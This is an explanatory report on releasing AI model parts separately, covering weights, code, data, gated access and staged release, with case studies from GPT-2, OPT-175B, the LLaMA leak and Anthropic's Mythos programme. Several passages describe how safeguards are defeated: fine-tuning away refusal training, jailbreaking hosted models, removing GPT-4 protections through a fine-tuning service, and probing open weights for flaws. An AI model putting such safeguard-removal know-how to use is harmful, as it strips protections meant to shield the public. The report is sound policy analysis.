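# Granular release of AI model weights and source code, and government support for it

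## What is published when an AI model is released?

In a granular release, the developer of an AI model decides separately for each part of the model whether to publish it, who may have it, when, for what uses and with which capabilities left in. The parts differ a good deal in what they let an outsider do, and most of the argument about release concerns one of them, the weights. Public debate is usually limited to two choices, putting a model online for anyone to download or keeping it on the company's own computers.

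### The parts of a model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them, called the inference code. When a user types a question, the program splits the text into short pieces known as tokens, turns these into numbers, and runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The architecture is the plan of the layers, which developers normally publish along with the inference code.

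Training sets the weights, starting from more or less random values. The training code runs the model on examples from the training data, measures how far its predictions fall from the real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large language model, the data runs to trillions of tokens, according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the last checkpoint is the finished model.

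Documentation describes all this for outsiders. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known risks, and a data card summarises the training data's contents. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components, including test code, test data and intermediate checkpoints, but sorting them into five groups is enough for most purposes.

| Part | What it is | What a person can do with it alone |
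|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Study them, or load them into any program that fits the architecture |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model | See how the model is built, but run nothing |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and produce the weights | Copy the method, given data and hardware of one's own |
| Training data | The text, images or other examples | Search it for private, biased or dangerous material, or train a different model on it |
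| Documentation | Reports, test results, model and data cards | Learn what the developer claims, with little means of checking it |

Weights and inference code together make a working copy of the model. The code is often easy to obtain. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, gives a few lines of instructions for loading the model into free, widely used software, together with some of Moonshot's own code. Withholding inference code therefore protects little when a model follows a familiar design. It would matter more for an unusual design, because the weights would be hard to interpret without a description of it.

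With the training code and training data, others can train a model from scratch if they can afford to. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published both in November 2026 for a family of small models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the smallest takes about a day to train on one server with eight Nvidia chips, and the largest about a week on 16 such servers. A university could afford to train any of them. Leading models, however, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. The argument over release is mostly about weights because someone who has them doesn't need to pay for training, while someone who has only the code and data does.

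### Fine-tuning, and why publication is permanent

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and continues training on a small, chosen set of examples. It works the same way as the original training, but the run is far shorter. NTIA found that altering an existing model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and expected the gap to widen. Developers use fine-tuning to add a language that the original data barely covered, or to adapt a model to legal drafting or medical notes. Other alterations need no new data. Quantization, for example, stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

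Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers typically fine-tune a model late in development to refuse dangerous requests, and further fine-tuning on examples of the opposite kind can undo that training. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have shown this repeatedly. Anyone who holds the files can also delete any filtering code that came with them. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but one person who has both can post the altered weights for everyone else to use.

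Model weights can be copied like any other file. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites where developers share models and code, can delete weights they host, and Bengio and colleagues judge this to be a real obstacle to casual misuse. However, deletion does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Some releases also bypass these sites. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could take it down.

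The irreversibility of a release can be overstated a little. GitHub told NTIA in a comment that most files on the internet stay obscure unless a platform gives them an audience. Some models also far exceed the memory of a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and people who run models of that size tend to rent space in commercial data centres, which are subject to legal demands. A government might therefore make a withdrawn model inconvenient to run, but it could not undo the release.

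### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", which annoys people who work on open-source software, where the term has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which keeps the list of approved open-source licences, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To meet the definition, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

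The definition was contentious because it requires information about the training data but not all of the data itself. A developer must describe everything used in training, including material it cannot share, and list where others can obtain the public and purchasable parts. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that training data is the source code of a neural network, because the data programs it, so a definition that lets developers leave some out makes no sense. OSI replies that open-source AI should also be possible in fields where the law forbids sharing the data. OSI's shorter explanation, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists all legally shareable training data as a required component, which narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. A good description of the data may be enough for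 someone who wants to build a similar model, but it is much less useful for finding out which documents a model learned a particular falsehood from.

A person can have a model's files without having permission to use them, so the licence matters too. BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project, was released with its weights, data and code, but White and colleagues do not class it as open because its licence forbids certain uses. They also report that about 65 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no licence. Open-source licences were designed for code, and weights are closer to data. White and colleagues consider it legally unclear and untested whether these licences properly cover weights.

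Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight model. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face for anyone to run independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), under a licence the company wrote for it. Ai2's Olmicro is a current open-source family. Ai2 released all five models with their training data, training code and test results, plus 1,707 checkpoints that let researchers see when in training an ability appears. The largest Olmicro has 2.7 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of Kimi's number. Some fully open models are bigger, but the 70-billion-weight version of Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, built by Swiss public institutions, is still a fortieth of Kimi's size. For now, users mostly have to choose between a very large model and a fully documented one.

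### Downloaded weights and hosted access

The usual alternative to publishing weights is hosted access. The provider keeps the model on its own computers, and users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the model. Because each request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can look for signs of abuse, block an answer or close an account. A developer who has published weights does not see users' requests, because people run the model on machines the developer has no connection to and do not have to report what they do.

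Hosted models and models with published weights also differ in whether they can be withdrawn. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recounts how the US Commerce Department used an export-control order in 2026 to make the American company Anthropic take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. No order to a developer could do that to a model whose weights were already on thousands of disks. Whether this counts for or against hosting depends on who might need protecting. James Landay, the institute's director, cites the episode as a warning to users that they can lose a hosted model overnight in a dispute they have no part in.

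When a host finds a flaw in its model, it can fix the model once for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and Bengio and colleagues note that firms that built products on the old weights inherit their flaws. People who have downloaded the weights can try to fix flaws themselves, which customers of a hosted model mostly cannot do.

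Hosted models are also vulnerable. Users get round their safeguards with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaking. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and NTIA cites research that used it to remove protections from OpenAI's GPT-4. Attackers may also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. Open weights can also weaken closed models, since an attacker can search a downloaded model for flaws and then try them on a similar hosted one. Unlike the developer of an open model, though, a host has a chance to notice an attack and respond.

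### What people fear and what they hope for

Four kinds of misuse come up often. AI can help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use it this way. It might also help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. AI can also produce convincing text and voices for fraud, and sexual images of real people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud and abusive imagery as well documented, though without systematic data on how common they are. The evidence for the biological risk comes mainly from tests of what models can do.

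Open-weight developers share at least some of these worries. Moonshot reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). All four kinds of misuse are possible with hosted models too, but a developer that publishes weights cannot monitor, withdraw or repair the copies people download. How much that matters depends partly on what a wrongdoer could get elsewhere.

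The most familiar benefit of publishing a model is to research. More people can examine the model for faults, although they may not find them. Landay adds that the main advances in the design of modern AI, such as the transformer architecture that most language models use, came from published research that others could study in detail. That is a strong argument for publishing methods and code, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of any particular model.

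The second benefit is competition. A company or country that cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can start from someone else's weights, so a handful of firms control fewer decisions about price and access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies made a related case in an open letter in July 2026, warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Some signatories have a commercial interest because they sell the chips and computing capacity that such models run on, but the point about training costs does not depend on their support.

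A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to another company, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off without permission. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* describes how Nextcloud, a document-sharing and collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, chose another Ai2 model to run locally for similar reasons of privacy and control.

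### Why the choice came to look like open or closed

Much of the vocabulary came from software, where a program is a single kind of thing and its licence either grants the four freedoms or doesn't. White and colleagues note that the open-source movement has never recognised anything in between, so one essential component under a restrictive licence disqualifies the whole release. They keep that rule in their own framework, which grades how complete a release is but not how open it is. Their reason is that many companies have advertised restricted models as open source, which critics call "openwashing", and a strict rule makes the label harder to abuse.

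Once the public has a model's weights, the developer cannot go back to a more limited release. The decision to release them therefore does involve a real threshold, and governments and companies have organised their arguments around it. The presidential order behind the NTIA report concerned models "for which the model weights are widely available", and the 2026 industry letter is about open-weight models as a class.

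Both consider only the weights, although not all the benefits depend on them. Privacy and local control require the weights and inference code, but training data contributes little to them. Studying how a model acquired its prejudices requires the training data above all. Stanford HAI notes that a developer can release or withhold each component independently. A developer can also limit who receives the weights. In 2024, NTIA described how a developer might give them to vetted researchers but not to the general public.

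## What does granular release mean?

A developer who gives weights only to vetted researchers has decided both which component to release and who receives it. Researchers started to treat such decisions separately in 2019, when the main concern was fake video and text. By 2024 they had terms for most of the choices a developer faces.

### How the idea developed

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, wrote about programs that fabricate voices, faces and news articles. Some researchers in that field had begun to keep their code private, despite a strong custom in machine learning of publishing everything. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted to offer more than these two options, so they asked what a developer releases, when, and to whom. A developer might publish a working program, the source code, the training data, the trained model or only a paper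 describing the idea. The developer could publish immediately, on a fixed later date, after a regular review of the risks, or after some outside event, such as another group reproducing the work. The developer could give access to the public, to applicants approved one at a time, or to people who have passed an audit and may then see everything at a certain safety level, similar to the levels biology laboratories use to decide which precautions a microbe requires.

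They also described an "access ratchet". A capability may start as a published idea, become code that a specialist can run, and end as a website that anyone can use, and access rarely narrows again. Researchers could synthesise fairly convincing faces for well over a year before websites let people do it with a click. Anyone setting up fake accounts could then use a face that a reverse image search would not trace to a real person.

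Ovadya and Whittlestone did not think careful release would solve the whole problem. A group that ignores a shared limit gains an advantage over those that respect it. Two pieces of research that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together, which is a problem for anyone who plans to release a model piece by piece.

A developer can let people use a system without giving them any part of it. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes "controlled, arm's length interactions" in place of open distribution, so that people can use a system's safe capabilities while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. The developer has to restrict what users do and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering the system to escape those restrictions. Anyone who holds the weights can modify them, so structured access in practice mostly means hosted access.

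A year after Shevlane, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options on a six-level scale, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | An example from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions or parts, over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
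| Hosted | A page or app for sending requests and reading answers | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, while the developer withholds some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Releases lower in the table make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice from the level of release, because a developer can offer a hosted model, an API or a download either to everyone or only to selected people. Gates work less well for downloads, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see whether an approved user has passed the files on. Solaiman still thought gates were worth having because they create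 some obstacle, but she noted that whoever runs a gate gains power over who gets to work on AI.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, took up Solaiman's gradient and asked when a developer should stop short of its open end. They thought that openness had so far done much more good than harm, and they did not say that any model of 2023 was already too dangerous to publish. They doubted that this would stay true as models improved. They made five recommendations:

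1. Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to release with open weights, at least at first.
2. Developers should base the decision on a rigorous risk assessment, which has to cover what people could do by fine-tuning or altering the model as well as what it does unmodified.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that bring some of the same benefits, such as staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI.
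4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together write fine-grained standards for when to release each component, based on the risks of different combinations.
5. Governments should oversee models with open weights and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

The recommendation on fine-grained standards comes closest to granular release, and Seger and colleagues attached a first inventory of what each component lets people do. Besides weights and code, the inventory covers hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers. A rival who has the best values can skip an expensive search for them. The inventory also covers the know-how of experienced engineers, which releasing files would not transfer. Weights are usable only with the architecture, so a standard that judged each component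 separately would miss some risks. Seger and colleagues insisted on considering combinations, which partly addresses Ovadya and Whittlestone's worry that pieces harmless on their own could be harmful together. They called the inventory a start and wanted open-source communities to have a central role in finishing it.

Government oversight was bound to be the most contentious of the five. Seger and colleagues argued that developers may lack the incentive to assess their own models thoroughly or to act on bad results. They conceded that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, as many advocates of open weights suspect.

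### Why one line is too simple

Solaiman warned that her gradient did not capture all the components and details of a release, as GPT-2 and BLOOM show. GPT-2 counts as staged because of how OpenAI first released it, and as downloadable today. Staged release is a way of moving between the other levels over time, so it doesn't really belong among them. BigScience's BLOOM sits at the fully open end of the gradient because the public can obtain all its parts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step lower because its licence forbids some uses. Both placements are reasonable, since Solaiman's levels describe what people can obtain and not how they may use it.

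Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) replaces the line with three lists. Model aspects are the things a person might have access to, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. Access styles are what the person may do with an aspect: sample answers from the model, inspect its internals, fine-tune it or otherwise modify it. Access groups are the people who might have access, including the company's own staff, government institutes, outside auditors, academic researchers and the public. An access decision combines a group, a style and an aspect.

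Suppose an auditor may inspect a model's weights on the developer's premises but not change them, while a paying customer may fine-tune the model through an API without seeing the weights. The auditor can see more but change less, so the two kinds of access cannot be ranked on a single scale of openness. A regulator might still care a great deal about the difference.

Kembery and colleagues' main complaint about a spectrum is that it suggests people can do steadily more with a model as it becomes more open, which may not be true. A hospital can run a model whose developer published the weights but nothing about training. Someone tracing a model's errors to their origin would learn more from a developer that published the training data and code but withheld the weights. Which developer has been more open depends on what someone wants the model for.

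The three lists also have gaps. Access to one aspect of a model can reveal another. Solaiman reported that outsiders used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Kembery and colleagues regarded existing lists of access styles as provisional, and said there was little evidence about which kinds of access produce which benefits and harms.

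A developer's release decision also does not by itself determine who can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a component is available and how accessible it is, which depends on cost, ease of use and how well the component suits the user's needs. Meta offered the weights of Llama 3.1 405B as a free download, but even at reduced precision, running the model required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. People can use a closed model through a simple chat page without special equipment or skill, so it may reach more people than an open one, including more people who mean harm.

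### The five things a developer can grade

These schemes overlap enough to be combined. A developer can decide separately which components to release, to whom, when, for what uses, and with which capabilities left in the model.

A single release can put different components under different terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a new version of the Swiss public model, whose weights and training and evaluation code are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The Swiss team publishes the datasets it built itself, but outsiders can get third-party data from the original providers. The fine-tuning examples are released as one collection in which each part keeps its original licence. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, also count computing power and system prompts among the elements of AI. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places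 before the user's input, and the developer can publish or withhold it like any other component. Terms can also differ between versions. NTIA gives the example of an open base model with a closed product built from it.

A model can be released to the public, to registered users, or to a few named organisations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests limiting downloads of the riskiest useful models to researchers with checked credentials. The idea comes from medical archives such as UK Biobank, which give data to approved users and hold them to security rules. If the developer approves the users, however, it can choose its own critics. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies control access instead, and sorts access by purpose into learning, exploration and frontier work. This might reduce the developer's power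 over its critics, but only by transferring that power to officials.

Time differs from the other four because it is the schedule on which they change. This has made the term "staged release" rather vague. *Staged release*, an online post about the practice, says the term once meant publishing the weights of weaker versions before those of the full model. For hosted models, it may now mean starting with a weaker version (a limit on capability), with fewer users (a limit on recipients), or with functions such as fine-tuning switched off (a limit on permitted use). A company's promise of a staged release therefore means very little until the company says what will change at each stage. *Staged release* also expresses doubt that stages add much when a new model is only slightly better than its predecessors.

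A host can enforce limits on use by refusing requests or closing accounts. Once weights have been downloaded, the developer must rely mainly on the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it. Seger and colleagues add that breaches are hard to trace and that a person planning serious harm will not worry about a licence. A licence still has some effect on companies with assets and a reputation to lose, so it can help when the concern is commercial use or careless deployment.

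Finally, a developer can limit what the model is able to do by releasing a smaller version or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control who receives them, and restrictions on use depend on goodwill or legal enforcement. Limits on ability remain, because copying a model does not give it an ability it lacks. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering the training data one of the most durable defences available. It describes the defence as incomplete, because a user can still supply the missing information when asking a question.

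### One model, three dates

An invented example shows how the five decisions fit together. Heron is a large model that is good at writing software and at finding security flaws in other people's software. Its developer has also made Heron Small, a much weaker version that has little skill at finding flaws. The developer plans to release the two models as follows.

| Date | 40 vetted security teams | Ten approved university labs | Everyone else |
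|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Hosted access to Heron, security work allowed; weights and inference code of Heron Small | Hosted access to Heron, security work refused; weights and inference code of Heron Small | Weights and inference code of Heron Small |
| 1 June | No change | Heron's weights, inference code and training code, by gated download | Hosted access to Heron, security work refused |
| 1 December | Heron's weights and inference code | No change | Heron's weights and inference code |

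Calling Heron open or closed would be uninformative for most of the year. In July, the university labs have the weights and training code but are bound by an agreement, and the security teams have the most useful hosted version. The public can use Heron for most purposes but can download only the weaker related model. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 in a broadly similar order, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an API, and finally as weights.

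The release of Heron Small on the plan's first day is irreversible, since nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it, so the developer has chosen the model that can do least harm. The hosted access that begins in March is reversible. If a security team misuses Heron, the developer can close its account that afternoon, or withdraw the model from all 40 teams. The developer cannot take back what the teams have already learned, including any flaws Heron has found for them. Users may also have saved enough of Heron's answers to help train an imitation, which is why Shevlane's proposal covers reverse engineering as well as misuse.

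The gated download in June is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The agreement can require the labs to delete the files when the developer asks, but the developer cannot check every disk, and people who have read the training code will remember how it works. If one lab leaks the weights in July, the public will have them five months before the planned release. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, and a developer who would regard one as a disaster should keep the weights on its own machines. The public's hosted access, which starts on the same day, carries no such risk, and the developer can tighten its filters or switch it off.

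Publishing Heron's weights in December cannot be undone, and it ends most of the earlier distinctions. Anyone can then fine-tune the model to remove its refusal to do security work. The security teams lose their advantage over attackers, except for whatever they have already fixed. Only the training code remains restricted, which matters mainly to people who could afford to train another Heron.

The developer can still postpone or cancel until 1 December, which is the main advantage of putting the irreversible steps last. But waiting also takes research time from labs without the weights, and a later release can't restore it. Kembery and colleagues argue that if present models are fairly safe and future ones are not, now may be the critical time for safety research, and researchers need substantial access to do it. By December, the ten labs that receive Heron's weights in June will have had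 six months to study them. A lab that the developer turned away will have had only the public hosted version.

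## What happened when developers released models in stages or to selected users?

Real releases have been less orderly than the Heron plan. OpenAI released one model in stages over nine months in 2019. Meta gave weights to approved researchers in 2022 and 2023. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let selected organisations use its most capable models while keeping the models on its own computers. These releases ran into different problems because the developers held back different things.

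### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a text generator that could write a plausible news story from a fake headline, though longer pieces tended to go off topic. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest for spam, fake reviews and fake news. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company at first simply withheld the full model, and adopted the plan it called "staged release" in May. OpenAI later described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

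| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample text from all four versions, and a basic detector of GPT-2's writing |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A first report on the release, and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector, and an updated report |

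The intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks of one version before it published the next. OpenAI also let four research groups examine the full model before its public release, so it combined a staged release with a small release to selected users. When OpenAI published the August version, it said that misuse of that version or a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the largest one.

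The most useful findings came from Cornell University, which tested whether people believed articles written by GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result doesn't measure the credibility of the model's unselected output. OpenAI said in August that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

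By November, Cornell had scored three of the versions for credibility out of ten. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that the full model was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version, and became more inclined to release it. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because about three-quarters of the total increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI released in August while saying it had grown more cautious. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can justify every release and still end up releasing a model it would not have released at the outset.

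To test deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The altered models produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had done so.

Detecting the model's text turned out to be hard. OpenAI's November detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. If a website checked a million posts written by humans, a detector that misjudged 5 per cent of them would wrongly flag 50,000, while one that met OpenAI's standard would wrongly flag between 100 and 1,000. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help other researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people evade it.

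OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of GPT-2 being misused. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own copy without waiting for a release.

### The students who built their own

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience with language models trained a 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2 and put the weights online. They released them in late August, days after the third stage of OpenAI's own release and more than two months before the last. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it.

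OpenAI had trained its model on text from about eight million web pages, but had published only a sample of 260,000 documents and few details of how it cleaned the data. The students therefore rebuilt the collection by the same method, gathering pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

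They adapted their training program from the code for Grover, a similar text generator from Ai2 and the University of Washington, and reused most of its hyperparameters. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and held back the larger versions of their model, but their code made it much easier to produce the weights that OpenAI was withholding. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned of a similar problem that year, that one group's harmless release may supply what is missing from another's.

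Until then, the larger organisations had mostly shown restraint. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized copy. Hugging Face had adopted a staged approach, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own generator. But organisations that talked to each other could not stop two students with a grant of computing time, who thought restraint was a mistake in this case. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that defenders needed large language models because they were the best tools for detecting text from similar models.

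By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It released the full model after nine months, but an equivalent was available after about six.

At the time, Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Huyen's view has held up best. The delay gave OpenAI and four partner groups time to produce new measurements, and it kept the full model from outsiders for part of the year, but there is little sign that it stopped anyone from doing harm.

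### OPT-175B and the applicants Meta approved

Meta limited its largest model to selected users instead of releasing it in stages. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), anyone could download the code for its new language model and a set of smaller versions with up to 30 billion weights. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, was available only to approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, who had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta also published its logbook, a daily record of the training run that covered the hardware failures and other problems that papers usually leave out.

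Twelve weeks later, Meta (2022) reported more than 4,500 requests for access. It had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. The ratio of approved entities to requests, about 15 per cent, is not quite an approval rate, because individuals as well as institutions had applied, one approved university might account for several requests, and Meta was still granting access gradually.

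Staff checked each application by hand before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who listed earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their project in detail. These criteria are a sensible way to confirm that someone is a researcher, but they favour people who already have a post and a publication record. They are less useful for judging whether an applicant will keep the files safe. The applicants' projects ranged from designing proteins and moderating online platforms to studying bias in survey interviews.

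Meta's records of who received the weights are unusually good, but they do not cover what recipients did with them, which is needed to judge whether restricting access worked. The model's size probably also helped to protect it. Meta's own setup used 16 Nvidia V100 chips, so a leaked copy would have been of little use to someone with a home computer.

### The LLaMA leak

That protection was weaker for Meta's next model. LLaMA came in four versions, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and Meta reported that even the 13-billion version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta again offered the weights to researchers case by case under a noncommercial licence. It published the inference code, so the public lacked only the weights.

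On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them over BitTorrent. Three days later Meta sent Hugging Face a takedown request, and it subsequently sent GitHub one about a program that downloaded the model from another site. Hugging Face and GitHub complied. But Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that people on 4chan were by then claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process and that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

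Any recipient, or anyone with access to a recipient's files, could have leaked the model, so each approval had added to the risk. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had considered using an API or its own controlled environment instead.

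The senators also complained about the model's behaviour. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, LLaMA wrote it, while ChatGPT refused. Meta had released LLaMA without fine-tuning it to refuse such requests, which might have been defensible for a research tool used by known researchers. But this left restricted access as the main safeguard, with almost no other protection once it failed.

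After three months, the senators could cite only modest harm in their letter. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers, but Meta had intended LLaMA for academic researchers. The senators reasonably expected spammers and other criminals to adopt LLaMA, though they had no cases to cite. They also accepted that open models keep a few companies from dominating the field and help outsiders find flaws.

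### From approved recipients to forbidden uses

Meta soon stopped choosing who could have its models. On 18 July 2023 it released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said that the first model had drawn more than 100,000 requests for access, or about 700 a day, compared with roughly 50 a day in OPT-175B's first twelve weeks. Staff could hardly have checked so many by hand with the same care, so screening applicants for Llama 2 would have had to be slower, less strict or much more expensive.

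Meta argued that wide access was safer because many developers would test the models and find problems quickly. It did not present the change as a response to the leak. It also moved some of the protection into the model by fine-tuning the chat versions for safety and having its own staff and outside testers attack them with hostile prompts. An acceptable use policy listed prohibited uses.

Once the weights were public, Meta depended on users to obey that policy. If Chinese military projects did use its models, as in the allegations that Özcan and colleagues cite, Meta could do little to stop them. It had been able to get leaked copies of LLaMA removed from American websites because the companies that run them respond to copyright notices, but it had no similar power over a military laboratory in China. It is unclear from the allegations how much the models helped the Chinese military, or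 whether another model would have worked as well.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's releases in 2026 differed because every model was hosted, so users had no weights to leak. They provide evidence about choosing recipients, but not about sharing weights.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. It gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By early June, Anthropic had widened the programme to about 200 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. The programme was meant to create a defender-first window, a period in which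 selected defenders have a model before it is released publicly.

How dangerous Mythos was is partly in dispute. The UK government's AI Security Institute ranked it first among the models it tested in a simulated network attack. Anthropic said that Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In Anthropic's tests against a simplified version of Firefox, Mythos gained full control in 72.4 per cent of attempts, but this fell below 5 per cent when testers removed the two easiest flaws. Outsiders separately tested eight open models, and all eight could identify one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This suggests that Anthropic was withholding a somewhat smaller advantage than its announcement implied. It doesn't show that the open models are equal to Mythos, because recognising one known flaw is much easier than finding thousands of new ones.

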